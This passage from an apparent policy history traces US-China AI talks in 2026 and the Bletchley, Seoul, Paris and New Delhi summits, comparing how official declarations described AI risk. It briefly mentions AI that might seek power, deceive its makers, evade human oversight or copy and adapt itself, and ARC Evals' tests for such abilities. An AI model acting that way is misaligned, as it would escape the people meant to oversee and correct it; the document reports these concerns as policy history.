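At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed on military AI. In one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a missile-defence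 system that fires automatically, but the second might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the one in Lima because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but it too concerns what armed forces let their machines do. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, which is a very vague phrase. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant.

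### How Chinese officials and experts describe the danger

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean protection against AI that escapes human control, hacked power stations or threats to political stability. Chinese texts often treat these concerns together.

Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization with government backing. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had taken part in the first IDAIS meeting. He and his co-authors describe China's guidelines as a response to "the risks of technological loss of control", and include a chapter on preventing major global risks. But they also count about 7,900 recorded AI incidents in 2024, up from about 400 in 2019, most of them involving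 ordinary problems such as software security, privacy and transparency. They treat inequality between countries as part of the problem too, criticize export controls and "technological blockades" for making cooperation harder, and propose a system centred on the United Nations as the remedy.

Chinese diplomats make the same case. In September a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether the new channel meant that China had adopted the narrower American approach, limited to safety and warnings. The spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports that another spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded in November to a declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries. She called AI the common wealth of all humanity and rejected "small circles" that exclude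 others.

China's preference for the United Nations is partly sincere, but it also serves China's interests. Most member states have no leading AI company and want access to the technology, and China has courted them with models that anyone can download. Export controls would probably get more attention at the UN, where these states have a vote, than in a meeting with Americans.

### Whether each side is trying to slow the other

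Many people in both countries distrust the talks. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted a dialogue because it feared losing the race, and would keep tightening its controls anyway. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials who supported talks said the meetings would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, a reason unlikely to reassure Chinese critics.

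Events in 2026 support the Chinese commentators' prediction. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead. But the talks themselves have not slowed anyone, even if either side entered them to hold the other back. Neither government has promised to limit a training run or delay a model.

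Thomas Greminger, a Swiss ambassador who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), thinks self-interest is enough to make America and China cooperate on AI risk. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (August 2026), he argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe and that rivals have cooperated before on the ozone layer, disease and nuclear proliferation. He supports a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk", proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. Under it, states would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together, without accepting heavy regulation.

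Greminger's compact requires so little that both governments could probably sign it, but it would do more to help them share warnings than to encourage restraint. The ozone agreement worked because chemical companies had substitutes for the gases they gave up, and scientists could measure the damage. But an AI company that gives up a more capable model has nothing equally good to sell, and officials still disagree about how large the danger is.

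### What the unofficial talks can take credit for

Greminger quotes the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction in full, so he had certainly read it. It is harder to tell whether the sentence influenced the official texts.

Xi told Trump in September that AI should remain "always under human control", according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The phrase most likely came from Xi's own government, though it resembles the scientists' statements. Chinese ethical guidelines used the same wording in 2021, as did the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published on 18 October 2023, the day the first IDAIS meeting opened.

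The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a more plausible influence on the Lima agreement than IDAIS, because it dealt with military AI and had been running for five years. Its participants may well have helped Chinese officials get used to the principle in the agreement. But the three Western nuclear powers had already stated that principle publicly, and American diplomats could have raised it with Beijing themselves.

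The incident channel most resembles an IDAIS proposal. The scientists in Venice had asked governments to report incidents to one another two years before Washington and Beijing agreed to do so. But the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and officials who remembered the Cold War might have thought of a similar channel on their own. No participant in the 2026 negotiations has publicly credited the scientists.

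The red lines are distinctive enough that borrowing from them would be easy to spot. The September text contains no ban on AI that copies itself, seeks power or deceives its makers, and Bessent did not mention one in his account of Shenzhen.

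## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023

The American and Chinese governments had both endorsed a warning that AI could do "catastrophic" harm before their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. They did so on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had invited them to a summit on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Eight months earlier, his government's AI policy had focused mainly on helping companies innovate.

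### How the subject reached the prime minister

In its March 2023 white paper on regulating AI, the UK government relied on existing regulators and wrote that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". A new central team would watch for dangers that no single regulator covered. These included existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could perform any intellectual task a human can), which the government classed as "high impact but low probability". The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) welcomed this passage in a published response and said it looked forward to advising ministers.

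Officials need more than a few days to write a white paper, so somebody in the British government knew the argument before the pause letter became public at the end of March. In May, newspapers reported that the prime minister's office had acknowledged an "existential" risk for the first time. This was correct for that office, but another part of the government had used the word in March.

In April the government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student, joined the technology department the same month. According to the taskforce's chair, Rajkumar was still the only frontier AI researcher among the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants in June, and "materially influenced" much of what Britain then did on AI safety.

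Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It almost certainly prompted the next day's newspaper reports. The meeting is therefore more likely than the pause letter to have been the immediate cause of the acknowledgement, although the statement doesn't identify who raised the subject.

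Two weeks later, on 7 June, Sunak announced the summit. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, paraphrases the sentence the Center for AI Safety had published eight days earlier, saying that experts had warned that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. But the press release also promotes British industry. It includes praise from the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic, announces that the American software company Palantir will make Britain its European headquarters for AI, and argues that leaving the European Union lets the country act faster. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported the following week that Sunak hoped Britain might host a global regulator. A prime minister would have held this summit whether he wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe or to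 raise Britain's standing.

### Blair, Hague and a national laboratory

On 13 June, Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader and foreign secretary, asked Sunak to go much further. They had published a joint report on science and technology in general in February, and their second, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague 2023), was about AI. It listed six kinds of risk, beginning with technical faults such as biased hiring software and ending with existential risk, by which they meant that badly aligned systems smarter than humans might seize "ultimate control".

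They proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, loosely resembling CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its staff would test the most capable models, judge whether superintelligence was likely within two years, and help coordinate a slowdown. Within five years it was to become the "brain" of an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The law might require companies to hand over their code and other details of their models.

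Blair and Hague said that industry figures had "privately warned of major risks", while the government's advisers had overlooked large language models until ChatGPT made headlines. They recommended abolishing the government's AI Council and listening more to leading technology companies. This advice is awkward because they also argued that competition keeps those companies from putting safety first and that the companies might become more powerful than the state.

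Blair and Hague also wanted the taskforce's head to report directly to the prime minister. Five days after their report was published, the government announced that the taskforce's new chair would report to Sunak and the technology secretary. That was too soon for the report to have caused the arrangement, though Blair and Hague could have made the same case in private.

### The taskforce and its advisers

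The new chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had founded the concert-listings company Songkick. In an essay that April, before Sunak appointed him, Hogarth had called for a slower race towards "God-like AI", which he thought could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Miotti (2023), a campaigner, quotes the essay with approval in *Taking control*, a paper published before the summit. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe.

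In September Hogarth renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report, which announced seven advisers (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Three worked in national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Two were AI researchers concerned about extreme risks: Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to organise the summit for Sunak.

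The taskforce also recruited partners, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Another partner, the Center for AI Safety, was to connect the taskforce to the wider scientific community. Just over three months after publishing its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the center was helping the British government prepare the summit. This is some of the best evidence in the eight cases of how the idea spread, because it shows who was involved and what they did.

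Hogarth reported that in eleven weeks the taskforce had grown from one researcher with three years' experience of frontier AI to a team with more than fifty years' combined experience. He thanked its director, Ollie Ilott, a civil servant from Downing Street, for his "General Groves" energy. This was another nuclear analogy, since Leslie Groves was the American general who ran the Manhattan Project, though Hogarth was admiring the project's speed.

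The appointments soon drew criticism. That autumn Politico traced how organisations linked to effective altruism were gaining influence over British and American AI policy, as Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* noted. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good, and many of its members prioritise preventing human extinction. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and said it included several effective altruists. Byline Times also published the group's findings, as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), two days before the summit.

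These critics were right about the connections, many of which Hogarth had announced himself. It is harder to show that the advisers got what they wanted. Intelligence officials outnumbered AI safety researchers on the board, and the partners included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to develop tests of AI's effects on society. The taskforce's members probably influenced what governments discussed at Bletchley Park more than what those governments agreed to.

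### The same sentence in Strasbourg and London

On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen gave her annual speech to the European Parliament. *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023) quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full, attributing it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" without naming the center. No other official text from that year shows more clearly where its language came from.

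The quotation had much less effect on what she proposed. She asked Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. She called for an international panel of experts on AI's risks and benefits, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. None of these proposals required a concern about extinction risk, and the last would increase the number of companies building AI.

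Sunak quoted the same sentence six weeks later, on 26 October, at the Royal Society in London. He began by admitting that he would rather have talked about the technology's opportunities (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He described a complete loss of control to superintelligence as the "most unlikely but extreme" case, quoted the warning about extinction, and then told his listeners that they did not need to lose sleep over it "right now" (transcript, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*).

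His government had just published *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper on the dangers. Bengio and Christiano reviewed it, but so did Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of extinction. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent government policy. Ministers had publicly raised the possibility of extinction twice in two days without committing themselves to that view.

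### How the wording changed

Britain had been negotiating a joint text for some weeks. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a draft dated 16 October. The final text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), included several of the draft's phrases in altered form.

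| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI "may seek to increase" its own influence | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Duty to make AI safe | "must" | "should" |

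The third change matters most. It replaced the draft's description of machines that might pursue power for themselves with a description of a mismatch between what people intend and what a system does. The new wording covers both a superintelligence and the agent that went to the wrong place for its coin. A government that considered power-seeking machines to be science fiction could sign the final text without embarrassment.

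The declaration's sentence about "catastrophic" harm is narrower than many summaries of it. It concerns the "potential" for harm from frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced models then available, and from certain specialised systems. The harm may be "either deliberate or unintentional", so a signatory could have been thinking only of terrorists who use a model to make a virus. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and adds disinformation. An earlier paragraph covers bias, privacy, fairness and human rights, and calls all of them "critically important".

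The declaration does not mention extinction, existential risk or superintelligence. It also omits the comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics that both Sunak and von der Leyen had borrowed. It imposes no binding duties. The signatories say that companies building frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, but only "encourage" them to be open about their plans. Governments promise to study the risks, build their own policies and meet again. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total.

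Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, endorsed the text, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later. China's agreement was a diplomatic achievement, but Beijing gave up little by agreeing. The declaration twice allows for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and China had published its own call for human control of AI two weeks earlier.

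On the second day, a smaller group agreed to work together on testing, the summit's most practical step towards managing the danger. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China had joined in describing the danger, but neither it nor any Chinese company is on the list.

### The campaigners' test

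Before the summit opened, Miotti, who worked for the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, published a way to judge it that sorted the possible results into three grades.

- An "insufficient" summit would endorse voluntary measures, leave companies to police themselves and let them keep building larger models.
- An "adequate" one would acknowledge that continued development of frontier AI poses a risk of extinction, and agree in principle to limit it.
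- An "excellent" one would set concrete limits and commit governments to ending the race.

The declaration meets all but one of Miotti's criteria for failure. It does not mention extinction, relies on voluntary action and sets no limits, but governments did agree on some common principles.

Miotti also thought voluntary policies would fail because they let companies carry on unless tests found dangerous abilities in a model. In other high-risk industries, he argued, a company must first show that its product is safe. He wanted governments to demand the same of AI developers and to ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, roughly the amount used to train ChatGPT, except at a new international institute.

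As Miotti himself pointed out, nobody in 2023 knew how to prove that a large model was safe, so his rule would have worked as a ban. No government at Bletchley Park had come close to supporting one. An "adequate" result would have required the United States and China to accept limits on their leading companies only weeks after Miotti wrote. His test accurately measures how far governments were from the policy that AI safety campaigners wanted, but it is less useful for measuring how far they had moved since March, when Britain treated existential risk as one item for a team of officials to monitor. By November, 28 countries were discussing losing control of AI.

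### Optimists, doomers and security officials

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the declaration as recognising "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". Ciaran Martin, who had run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and attended the first day, disagreed. In *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, written soon afterwards at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, he reported a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" about what the problem was.

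The "doomers" feared human extinction. Their best advocate before the summit was Stuart Russell, who argued that people were deliberately trying, for the first time, to make something more intelligent than themselves and would probably succeed. The optimists saw few serious dangers. Meta sent two of them: its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister.

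Martin put himself among the "securo-pragmatists", who thought AI posed many separate problems, some of them severe, that governments could manage one at a time. He saw no single thing called AI safety, because preventing cyberattacks takes different skills and laws from protecting jobs or keeping people in charge of weapons. He wanted developers to build secure systems from the start and to be liable if they did not.

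The American delegation was closest to this third group. In a speech at the US embassy on the opening day, Vice President Kamala Harris described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She was using the doomers' word "existential" to direct attention to people AI was already harming. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* quotes the speech and connects it with civil society's criticism of the summit.

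President Biden had also signed an executive order on AI just before the summit. It required developers of very large models to report to the government, and set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Some newspapers said the Americans had upstaged Sunak. Martin replied that a smaller country's summit had pushed a superpower to act. That is plausible, but the order was too long and detailed to have been written only for the summit. Unlike the declaration, the order imposed enforceable duties, which lasted until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

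The delegates' conclusions were less alarming than the publicity. According to CSIS's account of the official record, they considered the AI systems of 2023 "relatively easily controlled" and concluded that these systems "do not present an existential risk". They still wanted to decide which choices people should never hand to an AI system. They were more worried about models that anyone could download, since a company cannot recall such a model after discovering a dangerous ability in it.

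### The institutes and the scientific report

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own. In early 2024 the British institute reported that it had begun testing advanced models for harmful abilities before their release. Such testing was part of what Blair and Hague had wanted from Sentinel, but the institute lacked the legal power to make companies cooperate and had no role in slowing them down.

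Both institutes later dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the government announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and not on bias or freedom of speech. That June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British change suited Martin's securo-pragmatists better than it suited the doomers or those who had wanted more attention to discrimination.

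The second lasting product was a scientific report. British officials had proposed one in papers circulated with the October draft. They wanted an international panel to summarise existing research each year, with experts nominated by the countries at the summit. Von der Leyen had called for a similar body a month before, and Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman had done so in August. All of them could have taken the idea directly from the IPCC.

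At the summit, the UK government (2023) announced that it had commissioned Bengio to chair the report. This gave Bengio, who had publicly warned of extinction, an official role advising governments, though he had to work with experts who disagreed with him. Full editions of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The second was more guarded about loss of control than the one-sentence statement Bengio had signed in 2023. The report has outlasted the government that created it, and since July 2026 a United Nations panel has been doing similar work.

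### Did the summit give speculation too much weight?

Critics objected to the summit before it began. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, noted complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts argued that officials still focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on harms that AI was already causing. Many civil society groups were not invited and met at the British Library instead. CSIS reported that some of them believed powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety.

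Defenders of the summit's narrow focus could point out that the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) were already working on the rest of AI policy. Neither body included China, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia, so a short meeting on a narrow subject could achieve something that those bodies could not. The declaration also gave present harms their own paragraph. But its programme of future work deals only with frontier AI, so the declaration recognised bias and privacy without promising to act on them.

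Martin based his objection on experience. Ten or twenty years earlier, he wrote, governments had prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a single devastating attack that never came, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and foreign states steal data every day. He feared that officials would repeat the mistake with AI because their time and money are limited. He still thought the summit worthwhile and accepted that somebody should monitor existential risk.

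The comparison is a good reason for caution about claims of extinction risk, for which the evidence is still indirect. It is a weaker argument against the dangers the declaration named, since by 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had found software flaws that people had missed, and developers had added safeguards against biological misuse. Officials would also test models for such abilities in much the same way whether they feared a superintelligence or a criminal gang.

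The complaint about companies is harder to dismiss. Martin himself worried that established firms might welcome rules that kept out competitors, and the firms whose models needed testing had helped to draw up the arrangements. After the summit, the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged it a brief success for Sunak and mentioned speculation that he might one day look for a job in Silicon Valley. In September 2025 ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' appointments, considered his application to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). Anthropic was one of three AI companies whose heads had discussed existential threats with him in May 2023, when he was prime minister. His application does not show what he wanted in 2023, when he still hoped to win the next election.

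## The summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The governments at Bletchley Park had promised to meet again, and they did in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. After Seoul, each final text had more signatories than the one before and contained less about catastrophic risk. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi text, which both the United States and China endorsed.

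The table compares the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) with the declarations of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris and the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the meeting | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
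| Words for severe risk | "severe risks", including help with "chemical or biological weapons" and an ability to "evade human oversight" | None. The only risks named are those to "information integrity" | None. The nearest phrase is "potential security aspects" |
| Concrete commitments | A plan to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | A platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs | Nothing binding. Voluntary platforms and guides, including a "Trusted AI Commons" of shared tools |
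| Signatories | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund on the published list; 91 in all by 24 February |
| Notable refusals | China attended but did not sign | The United States and the United Kingdom | No leading AI power |

### Seoul: thresholds for severe risk

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and began to widen the agenda beyond safety by adding innovation and inclusivity. The ministers did not repeat the word "catastrophic" from the Bletchley Declaration, but they were more specific about loss of control than governments had been six months earlier.

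Negotiators at Bletchley Park had cut a phrase about AI that might seek to increase its own influence. Ministers in Seoul wrote that severe risks could come from a system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and gave deception and "autonomous replication and adaptation" as examples. A propensity is a tendency to do something, not just the ability to do it. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had become a partner of the British taskforce, used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability it tested for in language models. The matching wording is strong evidence that the ministers' text drew on AI safety research.

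The ministers also named a danger that diplomats already knew well, that AI could help "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons, and they connected it with the treaties banning those weapons. They planned to work with companies and scientists to define the level at which a risk becomes severe, and to have proposals ready for the next summit. They promised little else and said they needed more evidence on some risks. China took part in the discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but is not on the list of signatories.

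The day before, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, had made a more definite promise. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, commits each company to test what its models can do, set a threshold above which a severe risk would be "intolerable", and explain how its safeguards will keep the risk below that level. A company might decide, for example, that none of its models may give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus. If a model can do so and no safeguard is good enough, the company must not develop or deploy it "at all". Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit.

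The commitments came closer than any other text in the summit series to a rule for stopping development. But the companies would choose their own thresholds and judge whether they had crossed them, and they could later change their approach if they publicly explained why. Read literally, the commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model could fall outside them as rival models improved, even if it could still help someone make a virus.

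The procedure came largely from the industry. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, OpenAI's head of global affairs compared it to a framework her company had adopted the year before. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. The head of the Canadian company Cohere was pleased that attention had, in his view, moved since Bletchley Park to "the most pressing concerns", such as disinformation, data security and bias.

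Ten governments and the EU also agreed to coordinate AI safety research in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In September 2024, Belfield expected summits every six to twelve months to coordinate frontier model testing, and thought these summits might eventually lead to an international agency.

### Paris: from safety to action

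The ministers' statement in Seoul already used the title France had chosen for its summit, "AI Action Summit". President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment and announced €109 billion for AI in France. He also offered electricity from France's nuclear power stations, and AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports his joke that the country would not "drill, baby, drill" but "plug, baby, plug". In his closing speech he favoured cutting red tape, though DW adds that he still thought people would need regulation to trust AI.

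At the Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023, announced a €200 billion investment fund. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who doubts that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence, described the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. The organisers put discussion of Bengio's scientific report in a back room, and outside groups hurriedly arranged sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on extreme risks, was plainly disappointed, but he also noticed that the organisers said little about the harms AI was already causing.

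The declaration supports his account. Its signatories praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul meetings for advancing cooperation on safety and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention the thresholds that ministers had planned to propose by then. Most of the text concerns access to AI, jobs, energy and the needs of developing countries.

Vice President J. D. Vance spoke on the second day, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, in remarks quoted by Reuters, but "to talk about AI opportunity". Sunak had quoted a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, whereas Vance compared AI to a new industrial revolution. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that cheap technology from authoritarian states would chain a country to "an authoritarian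 master", a threat that came from foreign governments using AI rather than from AI itself.

### Why Washington and London did not sign

The American government gave no formal reason for refusing to sign, as the Law Gazette noted. Observers guessed that it disliked the text's language on inclusion and diversity, and Worldcrunch pointed to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive". Ó hÉigeartaigh repeats a report in The Times that Washington had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's effect on the environment, and the United Nations.

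If that report is right, the French hosts rejected two of the three demands. The signed text mentions the environment and the UN General Assembly but not existential risk. American pressure is therefore a poor explanation for the omission of existential risk. The hosts were willing to offend Washington over subjects they cared about, and existential risk does not seem to have been one of them.

In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, Twycross (2025), a British minister, explained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". On this account, Britain refused because the text was too weak on danger, almost the opposite of Vance's complaint. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy,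 found it "difficult to pinpoint" what ministers disagreed with.

Many people suspected that Britain was following the Americans. The prime minister's office denied it, telling reporters "This isn't about the US", according to BusinessCloud. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the philosopher John Tasioulas attributed the refusal partly to alignment with Washington and partly to an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* also considers domestic reasons, and notes that the government had put off its planned AI bill indefinitely.

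Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration a year later weakens the official explanation, because that text proposes no system of global governance and covers national security even less than the Paris statement did. By then the United States was also willing to sign. A British minister could answer that the New Delhi text at least has a section on secure AI and isn't meant to settle how the world should govern the technology. Still, Britain's two decisions match Washington's more closely than they match Britain's stated concern about security.

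### New Delhi: access and development

India presented its summit as the first in the series to be held in the Global South, and chose the motto "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". More than 300,000 people registered, according to the advisory firm DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The declaration's signatories wanted affordable AI, the infrastructure for poorer countries to use it, and new skills for workers. They "take note" of several voluntary schemes, including a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries could copy.

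In the short passage on danger, the signatories "recognize the importance of security in AI systems", along with voluntary measures by industry and policies that "enable innovation". India had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. A draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, already contains the new name and the final wording of the whole passage, so the change came before the leaders arrived. DGA Group says the EU reportedly withheld support from some initiatives that it thought duplicated the UN's work.

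The United States, China, Russia, Britain and Iran all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. By 24 February, 91 countries and organisations had done so, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public. Its vagueness also helps explain how so many rivals could endorse it.

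The companies' promises changed too. In Seoul they had agreed not to build a model whose risks they could not control. In New Delhi, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian company Sarvam AI agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI at work and to test their models in more languages. Testing in more languages has some value for safety, since safeguards that work in English may fail in Hindi. But Perrigo (2026) observed in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the new commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

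Some of the same executives predicted enormous changes. Sam Altman told the summit that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence", and Demis Hassabis thought AI could match people in all areas within five years. Governments had described the technology in more alarming terms in 2023, when it was far less capable.

### Four possible causes

The change of government in Washington explains much of what happened after January 2025. The Biden administration had signed the Seoul statement, while Trump's sent Vance to Paris and Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, to New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said there. DGA Group believes that outside pressure softened parts of the Indian text, but doesn't identify who applied the pressure. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers from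 the American endorsement of the New Delhi declaration, which is voluntary and non-binding, that Washington may accept cooperation on those terms. But Trump's return cannot explain why France renamed its summit, because France did so at least eight months before he took office.

The hosts' industrial interests fit those dates better. Macron came away from the Paris summit with his €109 billion, and in New Delhi two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, together pledged $210 billion. A government asking investors to pay for data centres has little reason to open with a discussion of human extinction. Britain had also used its summit to promote its industry, so commercial ambition alone does not keep catastrophic risk off the agenda. The difference may be in what each host was offering. Sunak hoped that Britain might host a global regulator, and concern about safety helped his case, while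 Macron and Prime Minister Narendra Modi were offering electricity, engineers and customers. This is an inference from timing and interest, since no published document shows French or Indian officials removing a reference to severe risk to please investors.

Poorer countries' demands for access also shaped the texts. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, complained that most developing countries were "left out in the cold" while a few companies and states raced ahead. More of these countries had a say as the meetings grew. Three African states signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, seven signed in Paris, and twelve were on the list published after New Delhi.

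Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined what African governments want from AI in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, issued between 2023 and 2026, and the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated how much weight each strategy gave to development and to safety. All fourteen scored high on development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high on safety. Six scored low on safety, including Egypt's and Senegal's. Leaders' speeches were sometimes more enthusiastic about AI than their governments' strategies. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber worries me more than AI", and his country's speeches scored low on safety, although its strategy scored fairly well.

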